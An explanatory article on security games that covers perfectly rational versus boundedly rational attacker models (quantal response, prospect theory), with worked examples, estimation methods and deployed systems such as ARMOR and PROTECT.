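# Quantal response and other bounded-rationality models of attackers in security games

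## Security games and the perfectly rational attacker

Security games are mathematical models in which a defender has too few guards to protect every place at once, and an attacker studies the guards' habits before choosing where to strike. Agencies in the United States have used these models since 2007 to randomize checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, assign air marshals to flights and plan Coast Guard patrols, according to the survey *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018).

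The early theory assumed a perfectly rational attacker, who always finds and picks the target with the highest expected payoff. Much of the later research replaces that attacker with one who behaves more like a real person. The best-known replacement is quantal response, in which the attacker may pick any target but picks those with higher expected payoffs more often. Other models draw on the psychology of risk, on rules of thumb, or on how people learn from earlier attempts. The choice of model matters because a defender with too few guards has to leave some targets unguarded, relying on a prediction that nobody will attack them. The choice may also be relevant to people who jailbreak language models by finding inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse.

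### How the game works

The defender moves first and commits to a random allocation of the guards. Nobody can know in advance where the guards will stand on a given day, but an attacker who watches long enough can learn the probabilities. The attacker then chooses one target. Game theorists call any game with this order of moves a Stackelberg game.

The coverage of a target, written x, is the probability that a guard is there when the attack comes. If the guard is absent the attacker collects a reward R, and if the guard is present the attacker suffers a penalty P. The attacker's expected payoff from a target is therefore

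U = xP + (1 − x)R.

For the defender the two outcomes swap places. The defender collects a reward when the guard is present and suffers a penalty when the guard is absent, so

defender's payoff = x × (defender's reward) + (1 − x) × (defender's penalty).

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from an online game in which people played the attacker. One gate was guarded with probability 0.59 and had a reward of 8 and a penalty of −3. Opening it was worth 0.59 × (−3) + 0.41 × 8, or about 1.5 points on average.

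The payoff structure is the full list of both players' rewards and penalties at every target. The only requirement is that a guard at a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The players' interests need not be exact opposites. At Los Angeles airport, for instance, the modellers allowed for an attacker who gains publicity even from being caught.

Working with coverage also keeps the problem small. Three guards can stand at eight terminals in 56 ways, but the defender doesn't need a probability for each one. If any guard can go to any target, eight coverages that add up to three describe the plan completely, and a sampling procedure turns them into daily assignments. This simplification can fail when guards have to follow fixed routes, as air marshals do when they fly out and back.

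### One guard, three targets

Suppose that a defender has a single guard and three targets with the following payoffs.

| Target | Attacker's reward | Attacker's penalty | Defender's reward | Defender's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | −3 | 5 | −5 |
| B | 5 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| C | 1 | −5 | 2 | −10 |

The attacker has the most to gain from target A. At target C, the attacker has little to gain and a lot to lose, but a successful attack there would hurt the defender more than one on any other target.

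A best response is the choice with the highest expected payoff given what the other player does, and a perfectly rational attacker always plays a best response to the defender's coverage. Against such an attacker the defender can reason as follows. With no guard anywhere, the attacker goes to A for 9 points. Each bit of coverage on A lowers that figure, and at coverage 1/3 it has come down to 5, level with an unguarded B. From then on there is no use in guarding A alone, since the attacker would just switch to B, so the defender has to push both down together. Lowering both by one point takes 1/12 of a guard at A and 1/8 at B. The remaining two thirds of a guard buy a drop of 3.2 points, and the guard's time runs out at a coverage of (0.6, 0.4, 0). The attacker's payoffs are then

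- at A, 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 9 = 1.8
- at B, 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 5 = 1.8
- at C, with no guard at all, 1.

C stays unguarded because the attacker still expects to gain less from it than from A or B. The defender would need another sixth of a guard to make A and B no more attractive than C.

This procedure minimizes the attacker's best available payoff. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, proved that any optimal commitment against a perfectly rational attacker does the same, provided a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of it, as at Los Angeles airport. The attacker's best payoff depends only on the attacker's own rewards and penalties, so the defender's penalty of −10 at C in the example has no influence on where the guard goes. If the penalty were −1,000, the coverage would still be (0.6, 0.4, 0). Because C is unguarded,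 the defender relies entirely on the attacker calculating the payoffs correctly to protect it.

The same theorem addresses the worry that real attackers may not watch the defender first. In games of this kind, the coverage is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides move at once, so the defender doesn't need to know whether anyone is watching. The defender does need to know the attacker's payoffs, which is a demanding requirement, while the attacker needs to know only the coverage and their own payoffs.

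### Ties, and what the defender counts on

At (0.6, 0.4, 0) the attacker is indifferent between A and B, but the defender prefers an attack on A. An attack on A gives the defender an expected payoff of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−5) = 1, while an attack on B gives 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × (−3) = −0.6. The standard theory assumes that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. Under this rule, the defender's optimal commitment against a perfectly rational attacker is called the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Here it is the coverage (0.6, 0.4, 0) with an attack on A, and the defender expects a payoff of 1.

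An attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour sounds implausible, but the usual defence is that the defender can induce the same choice with almost no loss. Moving one percentage point of coverage from A to B, giving (0.59, 0.41, 0), leaves the attacker with 1.92 at A and 1.72 at B. The attacker now strictly prefers A, and the defender still earns 0.9. A smaller shift brings the defender's payoff closer to 1 but cannot reach it, because a hostile attacker would choose B at the exact point of indifference. Without the favourable tie-breaking rule, this game has no best coverage, because the defender can always find one that is slightly better.

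Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that ties between targets are the normal result of using guards efficiently. In the four-target example that Sinha and colleagues work through, all four targets tie. The small shift in guard coverage meant to break a tie can be impossible when guards have fixed schedules. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) also found in *Beyond Best Response* that assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor overstates the defender's payoff once the attacker is even slightly random.

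### Two other ways to place the guard

A defender who does not want to rely on assumptions about the attacker's reasoning can play maximin, the coverage that makes the defender's worst case as good as possible. In the example, this coverage is roughly (0.262, 0.103, 0.635), which gives the defender the same payoff, −2.38, at all three targets. Most of the guard's time now goes to C, which a perfectly rational attacker would never choose, and A is so exposed that attacking it is worth almost 6 points to the attacker.

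Maximin coverage depends only on the defender's payoffs, while the equilibrium coverage in a game like this one depends only on the attacker's. Korzhyk and colleagues show the difference with one guard and three targets that tempt the attacker equally, where catching the attacker is worth 1, 2 and 3 to the defender and missing them is worth 0. Minimizing the attacker's best payoff means covering each target with probability 1/3. Maximin instead covers them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, giving the most coverage to the target where a catch is worth least. The two methods coincide in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other side's loss.

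The "spread" coverage (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is a compromise between these extremes. It moves 0.1 of coverage from each of A and B to C. The attacker's expected payoff is now 3 at A, 2.6 at B and −0.2 at C. A perfectly rational attacker picks A, and the defender's expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.

| Coverage of A, B, C | Attacker's payoff at A, B, C | Defender's payoff at A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
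| Equilibrium (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 1.8, 1.8, 1 | 1, −0.6, −10 |
| Spread (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 3, 2.6, −0.2 | 0, −1.2, −7.6 |
| Maximin (0.262, 0.103, 0.635) | 5.86, 4.17, −2.81 | −2.38, −2.38, −2.38 |

The spread coverage is worse for the defender if the attacker chooses A or B, and better only if the attacker chooses C. The standard theory predicts that attackers never choose C, so by that theory the spread coverage lowers the defender's payoff by one point with no benefit. Whether it is a mistake depends on how often real attackers choose C.

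### DOBSS and the Los Angeles airport

A game with three targets can be solved on paper, but one modeling an airport with several types of possible attacker needs an algorithm. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) presented one called DOBSS (Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver) in *Playing Games for Security*. It takes the payoffs and probability of each attacker type and computes the random allocation that gives the defender the highest average payoff when every type plays a best response.

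DOBSS does this with a single mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each attacker type there is a variable q at every target, equal to 1 at the target that the type attacks and 0 elsewhere, and a number a that stands for the type's best payoff. One line of the program connects them:

0 ≤ a − U ≤ (1 − q)M,

where U is the type's expected payoff at the target and M is a very large constant. The left half keeps a at least as high as the payoff of every target. The right half has no effect where q is 0, but where q is 1 it forces U to equal a. The attacked target must therefore be one of the best available. That line is the assumption of perfect rationality, and it leaves no room for a second-best choice. The program also picks q so as to maximize the defender's payoff, so ties go the defender's way automatically.

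Paruchuri and colleagues also use a small game to show how committing first benefits the leader. The leader chooses between rows a and b, and the follower between columns c and d. The payoffs in columns c and d, with the leader's listed first, are (2, 1) and (4, 0) in row a, and (1, 0) and (3, 2) in row b. If both move at once, the leader plays a, which is better whatever the follower does, so the follower plays c and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits publicly to choosing between a and b by a fair coin toss, the follower does better with d, and the leader averages 3.5.

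DOBSS became the core of ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), which the Los Angeles airport police began using in August 2007 to place vehicle checkpoints and in November 2007 to send dog patrols to terminals. Before that, Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, the police activated checkpoints on alternate days, a pattern anyone could learn. In the largest game for the dog patrols, the police had 784 possible actions. Each attacker type had eight, one for each of seven terminals and one for staying away. With four attacker types, DOBSS found the optimal plan within 80 seconds, while an older method could not solve games with more than two types in twenty minutes.

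Pita and colleagues compared the resulting schedules with ones that gave every option equal probability. Three dog teams placed by DOBSS did better than six placed uniformly, scoring 1.37 to −1.47 on one Friday. These scores assume the model's own payoffs and perfectly rational attackers, so they show that weighting the targets helps if attackers are perfectly rational, but not whether real attackers are. The field evidence is even weaker. Police made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport, but Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. ARMOR's early successors, including IRIS for the air marshals, also assumed a perfectly rational attacker. Yang and colleagues, who later tested alternatives on human players, thought this a reasonable starting point for a first generation of systems.

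### Bounded rationality

Perfect rationality requires complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the ability to solve whatever optimization problem results. The economist Herbert Simon coined the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s for his proposal to replace it with behaviour that fits the information and computing power people actually have. His example was chess, where choosing the best move by exhaustive calculation would mean examining more positions than there are molecules in the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* surveys the wide family of theories that the term now covers.

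A security game is much easier than chess. With eight targets the attacker has to work out eight expected payoffs, each from three numbers, and take the largest. People can still miss the best response in several ways, and De Nittis and Trovò (2018), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*, describe models of attackers that cover all of the following:

- Noise: the attacker leans towards better targets but makes errors, and so sometimes picks a worse one.
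- Distorted probabilities: the attacker reads the coverage correctly but acts as if it were higher or lower, as people do in many experiments when they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little.
- Simple heuristics: the attacker skips the calculation and goes by a few visible features, such as a large reward or a missing guard, and the second of these leads straight to C.
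- Learning from experience: the attacker returns to the kind of target where earlier attacks succeeded and avoids the kind where they failed.

These departures from rationality need not all occur together. According to the encyclopedia, the distortion of probabilities seems to disappear when people learn the odds by sampling rather than from a written description. An attacker who has watched a checkpoint for weeks has learned its coverage by sampling, while a laboratory volunteer usually reads the coverage off a screen.

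## Quantal response: costly mistakes are rarer

In the three-target example, the equilibrium coverage leaves C unguarded, which is safe only if nobody attacks C. Quantal response estimates how likely such an attack is. It assumes that attackers make a mistake less often when it loses them more expected points. At the equilibrium coverage, an attacker expects 1 point at C instead of the 1.8 available at A or B. This loss is small, so the model predicts that quite a few attackers will choose C.

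### The logit rule

Most work on security games uses logit quantal response, in which the probability of an attack on target i is proportional to exp(λU_i):

q_i = exp(λU_i) / [exp(λU_1) + exp(λU_2) + … + exp(λU_n)].

U_i is the attacker's expected payoff at target i, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly the attacker favours better targets. Only differences in payoff matter, because the attacker is exp(λ(U_i − U_j)) times as likely to choose target i as target j. At λ = 0.76, a one-point advantage makes a target about twice as likely to be chosen, and a five-point advantage about 45 times as likely.

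At λ = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the attacker picks a target at random. As λ goes to infinity, the attacker plays a best response and attacks only the best target. If several targets tie for best, the attacker chooses each of them equally often, so quantal response never breaks ties in the defender's favour. At the equilibrium coverage (0.6, 0.4, 0), an attacker with a very large λ attacks A and B half the time each. The defender's expected payoff is then 0.2, compared with 1 in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

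The exponential is convenient but not the only choice. In *Dinkelbach-Type Algorithm for Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium*, Černý, Lisý and colleagues (2020) allow any positive function that rises with the payoff, including logarithms and square roots.

### Deriving the rule from random errors

Suppose the attacker sees each target's true payoff U_i plus a random error, and picks the target that looks best. The error can stand for misperception, miscalculation or inattention, as Holt and Palfrey (2022) explain in *Bilateral Conflict*. The logit rule follows exactly if the errors at different targets are independent and each has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that such an error falls below z is exp(−exp(−λz)).

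The derivation takes only a few lines. Say that the error at target i is e, and write t for exp(−λe). Target i looks better than target j if the error at j is below U_i − U_j + e, which has probability

exp(−t × exp(λ(U_j − U_i))).

Independence lets us multiply these probabilities over all the other targets. We then average over e, which in terms of t means weighting the product by exp(−t) and integrating from 0 to infinity. The weight equals the factor for j = i, so we are integrating exp(−tS), where S is the sum of exp(λ(U_j − U_i)) over all targets. The integral is 1/S, and multiplying top and bottom by exp(λU_i) gives the logit formula.

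So a larger λ means smaller errors. Their standard deviation is about 1.28/λ, or 1.7 points at λ = 0.76, which is twice the gap between C and the other two targets at the equilibrium coverage. Normally distributed errors would lead to a slightly different rule, called probit, which has no such simple formula.

### The example at λ = 0.76

Yang and colleagues estimated a λ of 0.76 from earlier experiments with payoffs between −10 and 10, the same range as in the example. At the equilibrium coverage the attacker's payoffs are 1.8, 1.8 and 1, and the three exponentials come to 3.93, 3.93 and 2.14. About 39 percent of attacks therefore go to A, 39 percent to B and 21 percent to C. The defender's average payoff is

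0.393 × 1 + 0.393 × (−0.6) + 0.214 × (−10) = −1.98.

The spread coverage (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) changes the attacker's payoffs to 3, 2.6 and −0.2. Attacks on C drop to 5 percent, with 55 percent on A and 40 percent on B, and the defender earns −0.85. If attackers behave like this, moving a little of the guard's time to C was not a mistake. The best coverage against this attacker is close to (0.49, 0.33, 0.18) and earns −0.83, only 0.02 more than the spread coverage. Maximin still earns −2.38.

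| λ | Attacks on C at equilibrium coverage | Defender's payoff, equilibrium coverage | Defender's payoff, spread coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | −3.20 | −2.93 |
| 0.76 | 21% | −1.98 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 9% | −0.74 | −0.38 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.11 | −0.14 |
| infinity | 0% | 0.20 | 0 |

The spread coverage does better than the equilibrium coverage until λ is close to 2.9. At that level, a one-point advantage makes the attacker 18 times as likely to choose a target, so the equilibrium coverage is better in this game only against a very accurate attacker.

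A defender can do worse against an attacker who makes mistakes than against a rational one. Černý and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in a zero-sum game if the defender plans for the mistakes, because whatever the attacker loses, the defender gains. They also give a small non-zero-sum game in which the player who commits gets −2.2 against a rational opponent and −2.26 against a quantal one. The drop is larger in the three-target game, where the defender's best possible payoff falls from 1 to −0.83, because a mistake that lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.8 can lower the defender's by 10.

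### λ depends on the units

A λ of 0.76 can be interpreted as a level of rationality only if the payoff scale is known. Multiplying all the attacker's payoffs by 10 also multiplies the differences between them by 10, so λ must fall to 0.076 to keep the predictions the same. Similarly, a λ of 0.76 for payoffs in cents is equivalent to a λ of 76 for payoffs in dollars. Adding the same constant to every payoff does not change the predictions.

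Wright and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Predicting human behavior in unrepeated, simultaneous-move games*, point out that the same λ gives different predictions when all payoffs are multiplied by a positive constant, even though standard utility theory treats the two scales as equivalent. The model still makes sense if people do play more carefully when more is at stake. For a security agency, however, someone has to invent the numbers for an attacker's gain from a successful bombing, and a λ from a laboratory game carries over only if those numbers happen to have the right scale.

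### Duplicated targets

Under the logit rule, the odds that an attacker chooses one target over another depend only on those two targets, so adding a third target reduces attacks on both by the same proportion. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It distorts the rule's predictions when two targets are nearly identical.

Suppose C in the example is a terminal with two unguarded doors, and the modeller lists each door as a separate target with C's payoffs. The airport is unchanged, but the sum of exponentials grows by 2.14, and the predicted share of attacks on the terminal rises from 21 to 35 percent. The defender's predicted payoff falls from −1.98 to −3.40.

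The logit rule's derivation assumes an independent random error for each target, so splitting the terminal into two doors gives it two chances to look better than it is, which raises its predicted share. That is reasonable if attackers judge the doors separately. If they misjudge the terminal as a whole, both doors should share one error and together draw the original 21 percent. The logit rule treats both cases the same way, so the modeller has to decide what counts as one target before fitting the model.

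### Estimating λ from choices

The usual way to estimate λ is maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the observed choices most probable. If N people face the same coverage and N_i of them attack target i, the logarithm of the likelihood is

log L(λ) = λ × Σ N_i U_i − N × log Σ exp(λU_i).

The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to λ is the total expected payoff of the targets people chose, minus the total the model predicts. At the best-fitting λ, the average payoff the model predicts therefore equals the average expected payoff of the targets people chose.

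The second derivative is −N times the variance of U under the model's own attack probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the curve never bends upwards. It is concave, and a simple hill-climbing method cannot get stuck on a false peak. (If people do worse than random choice would, the estimate stops at λ = 0. If everyone picks a best target, it runs off to infinity.)

Data from one coverage give only a rough estimate of λ. If 21 of 100 people attacking against the equilibrium coverage chose C, the estimate would be 0.79. With 25 it would be 0.51, and with 15 it would be 1.30. Yang and colleagues therefore added up the log-likelihoods of 35 games, each played by the same 80 people, and estimated a single λ of 0.55. The sum of concave curves is also concave, so pooling the games does not make the estimate harder to compute. It assumes that one λ describes all 80 people in all 35 games.

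### Finding the defender's best coverage

Estimating λ is easy, but using it to place guards is much harder. Moving a guard changes both the outcome of an attack on each target and the chance that the attack happens. That chance follows an S-shaped curve as coverage increases. With λ = 0.76 and the other two targets unguarded, target A draws 95 percent of attacks at coverage 0, 76 percent at 0.2, 34 percent at 0.4 and 8 percent at 0.6. The first fifth of a guard removes 19 percentage points, the second 42 and the third 26. Because the returns first grow and then shrink, the defender's problem is not convex. It can have several local maxima, and a hill-climbing algorithm may stop at one that is not the best.

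Yang and colleagues addressed this with BRQR (Best Response to Quantal Response), an algorithm that uses a standard solver to search locally from 300 random coverages and keeps the best result. That result is not guaranteed to be the best possible coverage.

A better method came from Yang, Ordonez and Tambe (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategy against Quantal Response in Security Games*. The defender's payoff is a fraction, with the sum of exponentials at the bottom. Instead of maximizing the fraction, they guess a value r and ask whether any coverage earns at least that much. Writing V_i for the defender's payoff at target i, the answer is yes if some coverage makes

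Σ exp(λU_i) × (V_i − r)

zero or more. The denominator has gone, and each term now involves the coverage of one target only. If the answer is yes, the next guess is higher, and if it is no, the next guess is lower. In the three-target game the answer is yes for −0.9, as the spread coverage proves, and no for −0.8. Halving the interval between the worst and best possible payoffs, −10 and 5, narrows it to less than 0.01 in 11 steps.

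Each step still requires maximizing that sum, which is not convex either. Yang, Ordonez and Tambe give two methods. GOSAQ (Global Optimal Strategy Against Quantal response) replaces each coverage x with the variable exp(−λ(R − P)x), where R and P are the attacker's reward and penalty at that target. This makes the problem convex, so a solver can get within any chosen tolerance of the true optimum. PASAQ (Piecewise linear Approximation of optimal Strategy Against Quantal response) keeps the coverages and approximates each curve with short straight segments. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, the same type of problem that DOBSS solves for the rational attacker, and the error shrinks as the segments get shorter.

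In tests on random games with up to 1,000 targets, BRQR found worse coverages as the number of targets grew, and increasing its restarts from 20 to 100 barely helped. PASAQ with more than ten segments per curve nearly matched GOSAQ. When guards could take only certain combinations of targets, GOSAQ lost its guarantee and slowed down exponentially, but PASAQ solved games with 200 targets and 12,000 permitted assignments in under four minutes.

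That ability mattered for boat patrols, which have to follow feasible routes. PASAQ became the core of PROTECT, a system that the US Coast Guard used to plan patrols in the port of Boston and was extending to New York in 2012. PROTECT was the first deployed security-game system to replace the perfectly rational attacker with a quantal one, and An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013) describe it in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*. Its adoption shows that an agency can compute such patrols at a useful scale, but not that attackers in Boston follow the logit rule.

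The same idea works beyond guards and targets. In a general game, one leader action can affect all the follower's options, so the sum no longer splits into separate terms. There can also be many local peaks. Černý and colleagues built a family of zero-sum games that appears to have at least n − 1 peaks when the follower has n actions, and checked this by computer up to n = 100. Their algorithm uses the same guess-and-check search and substitutes new variables to separate the terms again. The search goes back to a 1967 method by Werner Dinkelbach for maximizing fractions. The algorithm ran up to 25.5 times faster than a single climb from one starting point. With the exponential rule, 20 such climbs never came within 1 percent of its solution. When logarithms or square roots replaced the exponential, a few climbs were usually enough, so the exponential causes much of the difficulty.

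### When both sides make errors

In the security game so far, only the attacker makes mistakes, but in the original theory every player can. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced that theory, quantal response equilibrium, in 1995. In it, every player responds quantally to the others and has correct beliefs about their choice probabilities. It generalizes Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Every finite game has at least one quantal response equilibrium for any λ, and some games have several.

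Finding a quantal response equilibrium means solving for all the players' probabilities together, because each depends on the others. A security game doesn't need this, because the defender commits first, with the help of a computer, and the attacker sees the coverage before choosing. Yang and colleagues add that noise in the defender's choice could only hurt the defender. Černý and colleagues call an optimal commitment against a quantal follower a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium. Recent work such as *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) also treats only the follower's choices as noisy.

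Some defenders have no solver, though. Azim and Abdallah (2024), in *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games*, study a person who makes quantal errors when dividing a security budget between two sites. As expected, they find that a lower λ makes this defender less likely to choose the best division.

### Can a quantal model fit any data?

Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok's *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008) shows that quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any pattern of choices in a given game if the modeller is free to choose the distribution of the errors. A good fit is then no evidence for the theory. For example, if 90 percent of attackers chose C at the equilibrium coverage, a modeller could explain this by assuming that errors at C tend to be large and positive while errors at A and B are small. Yang,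 Ordonez and Tambe nevertheless cite this article as support for quantal response as a model of human behaviour.

The objection does not apply to the logit rule, which fixes the distribution and makes it the same for every target. At the equilibrium coverage, C is the worst of the three targets, so under this rule it can never draw more than a third of the attacks, whatever λ is. A and B must draw equal numbers. Holt and Palfrey make a similar reply for the wider class of models in which better options are always chosen more often, and note that their own predictions do not depend on a particular formula.

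Holding λ fixed across games adds a much stricter test. If 21 percent of attackers choose C at the equilibrium coverage, λ must be about 0.8, and about 5 percent should choose C at the spread coverage. If the observed share at the spread coverage were 20 percent instead, λ would have to be about 0.23 in that game, so no single value would fit both games and the model would fail. A researcher who estimates a new λ for every game gives up this test and brings back much of the original problem.

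### Evidence from ordinary games

Wright and Leyton-Brown ran a test of this kind on ten published datasets of people playing two-player games once, without seeing the other player's move. The datasets contain 142 games and 13,863 choices in total. The researchers repeatedly estimated each model's parameters on nine tenths of the games and scored its predictions on the rest, so fitting the first set closely did not by itself improve a model's score.

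In 82 percent of the games, every Nash equilibrium assigned zero probability to an action that at least one player chose, so Wright and Leyton-Brown had to add a chance of random play before they could score the equilibrium predictions. Even with this change, Nash equilibrium predicted worse than every behavioural model on all but two of the ten datasets.

The main rivals to quantal response equilibrium were models of limited reasoning, in which some people pick at random, a second group responds to them, and a third group responds to the second. Each approach did better on about half of the datasets, but limited reasoning did better on the pooled data. The best of the established models was quantal level-k, which combines limited reasoning with quantal errors, so the errors and the shallow reasoning seem to be separate features of how people play.

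This result is more encouraging for security games than it first looks. Limited reasoning affects guesses about what the other player will do, and an attacker who can observe the coverage doesn't need to guess. Yang and colleagues left limited reasoning out for that reason. Without it, the best model reduces to its quantal part, although people choosing among guarded targets may make different kinds of mistakes than people playing small matrix games for a few cents.

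Holt and Palfrey tested a game in which an attacker chooses between two methods of attack while a defender chooses between two defences, each better suited to one of the methods. Both choose at the same time, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. Ninety-six University of Virginia students played in fixed pairs for 40 rounds. Halfway through, the payoffs from the first method changed. In one version of the game, for example, the first method earned the attacker 2 against the right defence and 8 against the wrong one, and in another it earned 6 and 12. The second method always earned 4 or 7.

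In Nash equilibrium, attackers do not necessarily use a method more when it becomes more effective, contrary to common sense. The defender should shift towards the improved method until the attacker is indifferent again. Raising both payoffs by the same amount should leave the attack rate at 33 percent, and doubling both should lower it.

| Attacker's payoffs from the first method | Nash prediction | Logit prediction (λ = 0.70) | Observed use |
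|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 33% | 36% | 33% |
| 3 and 6 | 50% | 41% | 49% |
| 6 and 12 | 33% | 59% | 61% |

The students followed common sense and used the improved method more often. Quantal response equilibrium predicts this because imperfect defenders adjust only partly, so the method remains worth using more often. Holt and Palfrey used one λ for both roles and all three versions of the game. They fitted it to the same choices they tested it against, which makes this a weaker test than Wright and Leyton-Brown's, although they had only one number to fit six attack and defence rates. Nash equilibrium came closer in the version with payoffs of 3 and 6.

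They also treated the second method's payoffs, 7 and 4, as unknown and inferred them from the students' choices. The quantal model's estimates, 7.1 and 3.7, were statistically compatible with the true payoffs, but the Nash model's, 7.6 and 3.1, were not. Assuming too much rationality can therefore produce wrong estimates of real attackers' payoffs when they are inferred from the targets attackers choose.

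The estimate of 0.70 can't be compared directly with the 0.76 from security games, because λ depends on the unit of payoff. The students earned ten cents per unit, so their λ was 0.07 for payoffs measured in cents. Yang and colleagues paid their players one cent per point when they tested defences built on 0.76.

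## Prospect theory and anchoring: attackers who misjudge odds and losses

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes systematic errors rather than the random ones a quantal attacker makes. In this theory, people fear losses more than they value equal gains, and they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The theory applies directly to attacks because an attack is a gamble between a reward and a penalty.

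### Values and weights

Prospect theory measures every outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, often a person's current position. Yang and colleagues place the reference point at 0 points in their security games and use the value function

V(C) = C^0.88 for a gain, and V(C) = −2.25 × (−C)^0.88 for a loss.

The exponent 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, so each further point matters a little less than the one before. The factor 2.25 makes a loss count a little more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. In the three-target example, the reward of 9 at A has a value of 6.9 and the penalty of −3 has a value of −5.9, so the attacker gives a loss of 3 points nearly as much weight as a gain of 9.

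A probability weighting function turns a stated probability p into the weight that a person gives it when deciding:

π(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ), with γ = 0.64.

| Stated probability | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 1 |

The probability weighting curve is shaped like an inverted S, steep at both ends and flat in the middle. The weights of an event and its opposite usually add up to less than 1. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is 0.87.

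The prospect of attacking a target with coverage x, reward R and penalty P is then

prospect = π(x)V(P) + π(1 − x)V(R),

and the attacker chooses the target with the highest prospect.

These functions come from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), in which Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. The students received a flat fee regardless of their choices. The median student valued a 5 percent chance of $100 at $14 and a 95 percent chance at $78. An even chance of losing $100 became acceptable only when the possible gain reached about $202. The median estimates were 0.88 for the exponent of both gains and losses, and 2.25 for the loss factor. The median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and Yang and colleagues' value of 0.64 lies between them.

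### The pull of a sure gain

At the equilibrium coverage (0.6, 0.4, 0), a prospect-theory attacker chooses the unguarded target C.

| Coverage of A, B, C | Prospect at A, B, C | Target attacked | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (0.6, 0.4, 0) | −0.29, −0.22, 1 | C | −10 |
| Spread (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.43, 0.38, −1.78 | A | 0 |
| Best against this attacker (0.578, 0.385, 0.037) | −0.13 at all three | A | 0.78 |

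At the equilibrium coverage, A and B have a positive expected payoff but a negative prospect value, so this attacker prefers C, which gives one point with no risk.

Loss aversion is the main reason the attacker chooses C. With the other parameters unchanged, any loss factor above about 1.26 leads to that choice. With the weighting function alone, and no loss aversion or diminishing sensitivity, the attacker would still prefer A.

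Weighting matters more once the defender guards C. Coverage of 5 percent lowers the attacker's expected payoff there only from 1 to 0.7, but it lowers the prospect from 1 to −0.33. The gain is no longer certain, and the attacker gives the small chance of losing 5 points more than twice its proper weight. This is why the defender's best strategy against this attacker can protect C with less than 4 percent coverage.

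There is some reason to doubt that last result. Tversky and Kahneman found that their formula fitted well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, but they warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. An attacker who ignores a 4 percent chance of meeting a guard would see C as a sure gain again, and the defender would lose 9.56. The curve may also have a different shape for attackers who play repeatedly, since De Nittis and Trovò describe repeated games in which the fitted curve was S-shaped.

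### A systematic error without noise

At the equilibrium coverage, a quantal attacker sometimes chooses C, but a prospect-theory attacker always does. The prospect-theory attacker is as deterministic as the perfectly rational one and differs only in what it maximizes.

The defender's payoff can therefore jump when the coverage or a parameter changes slightly. At the spread coverage, A leads B by only 0.05, so moving one percentage point of coverage from B to A would send every attack to B. Real choices are noisier than this. When the students in Tversky and Kahneman's study valued the same gambles in different sessions, their answers had an average correlation of only 0.55.

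Determinism also makes the model harder to fit. If one person picks a target other than the predicted one, the likelihood of the data is zero, so maximum likelihood does not work. Yang and colleagues instead counted how many choices the model predicted correctly. They tried about 320,000 parameter combinations on the 35 games they had used to estimate λ. The best combination had an exponent of 1 for gains, an exponent of 0.6 for losses, a loss factor of 2.2 and a γ of 0.6.

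These values change the prediction in the example, although both sets of parameters describe a loss-averse attacker. At the equilibrium coverage, the prospects become 1.31 at A, 0.78 at B and 1 at C, so the attacker chooses A instead of C and the defender earns 1 instead of −10. Large gains now keep their full value, and a loss of 3 points counts for less than before.

### BRPT and RPT

To compute the best coverage against this attacker in larger games, Yang and colleagues wrote BRPT (Best Response to Prospect Theory). It closely follows DOBSS, but the line that picks out the attacker's best target now uses the prospect instead of the expected payoff:

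0 ≤ a − prospect ≤ (1 − q)M.

Here a is the highest prospect available to the attacker, and q and M mean the same as in DOBSS.

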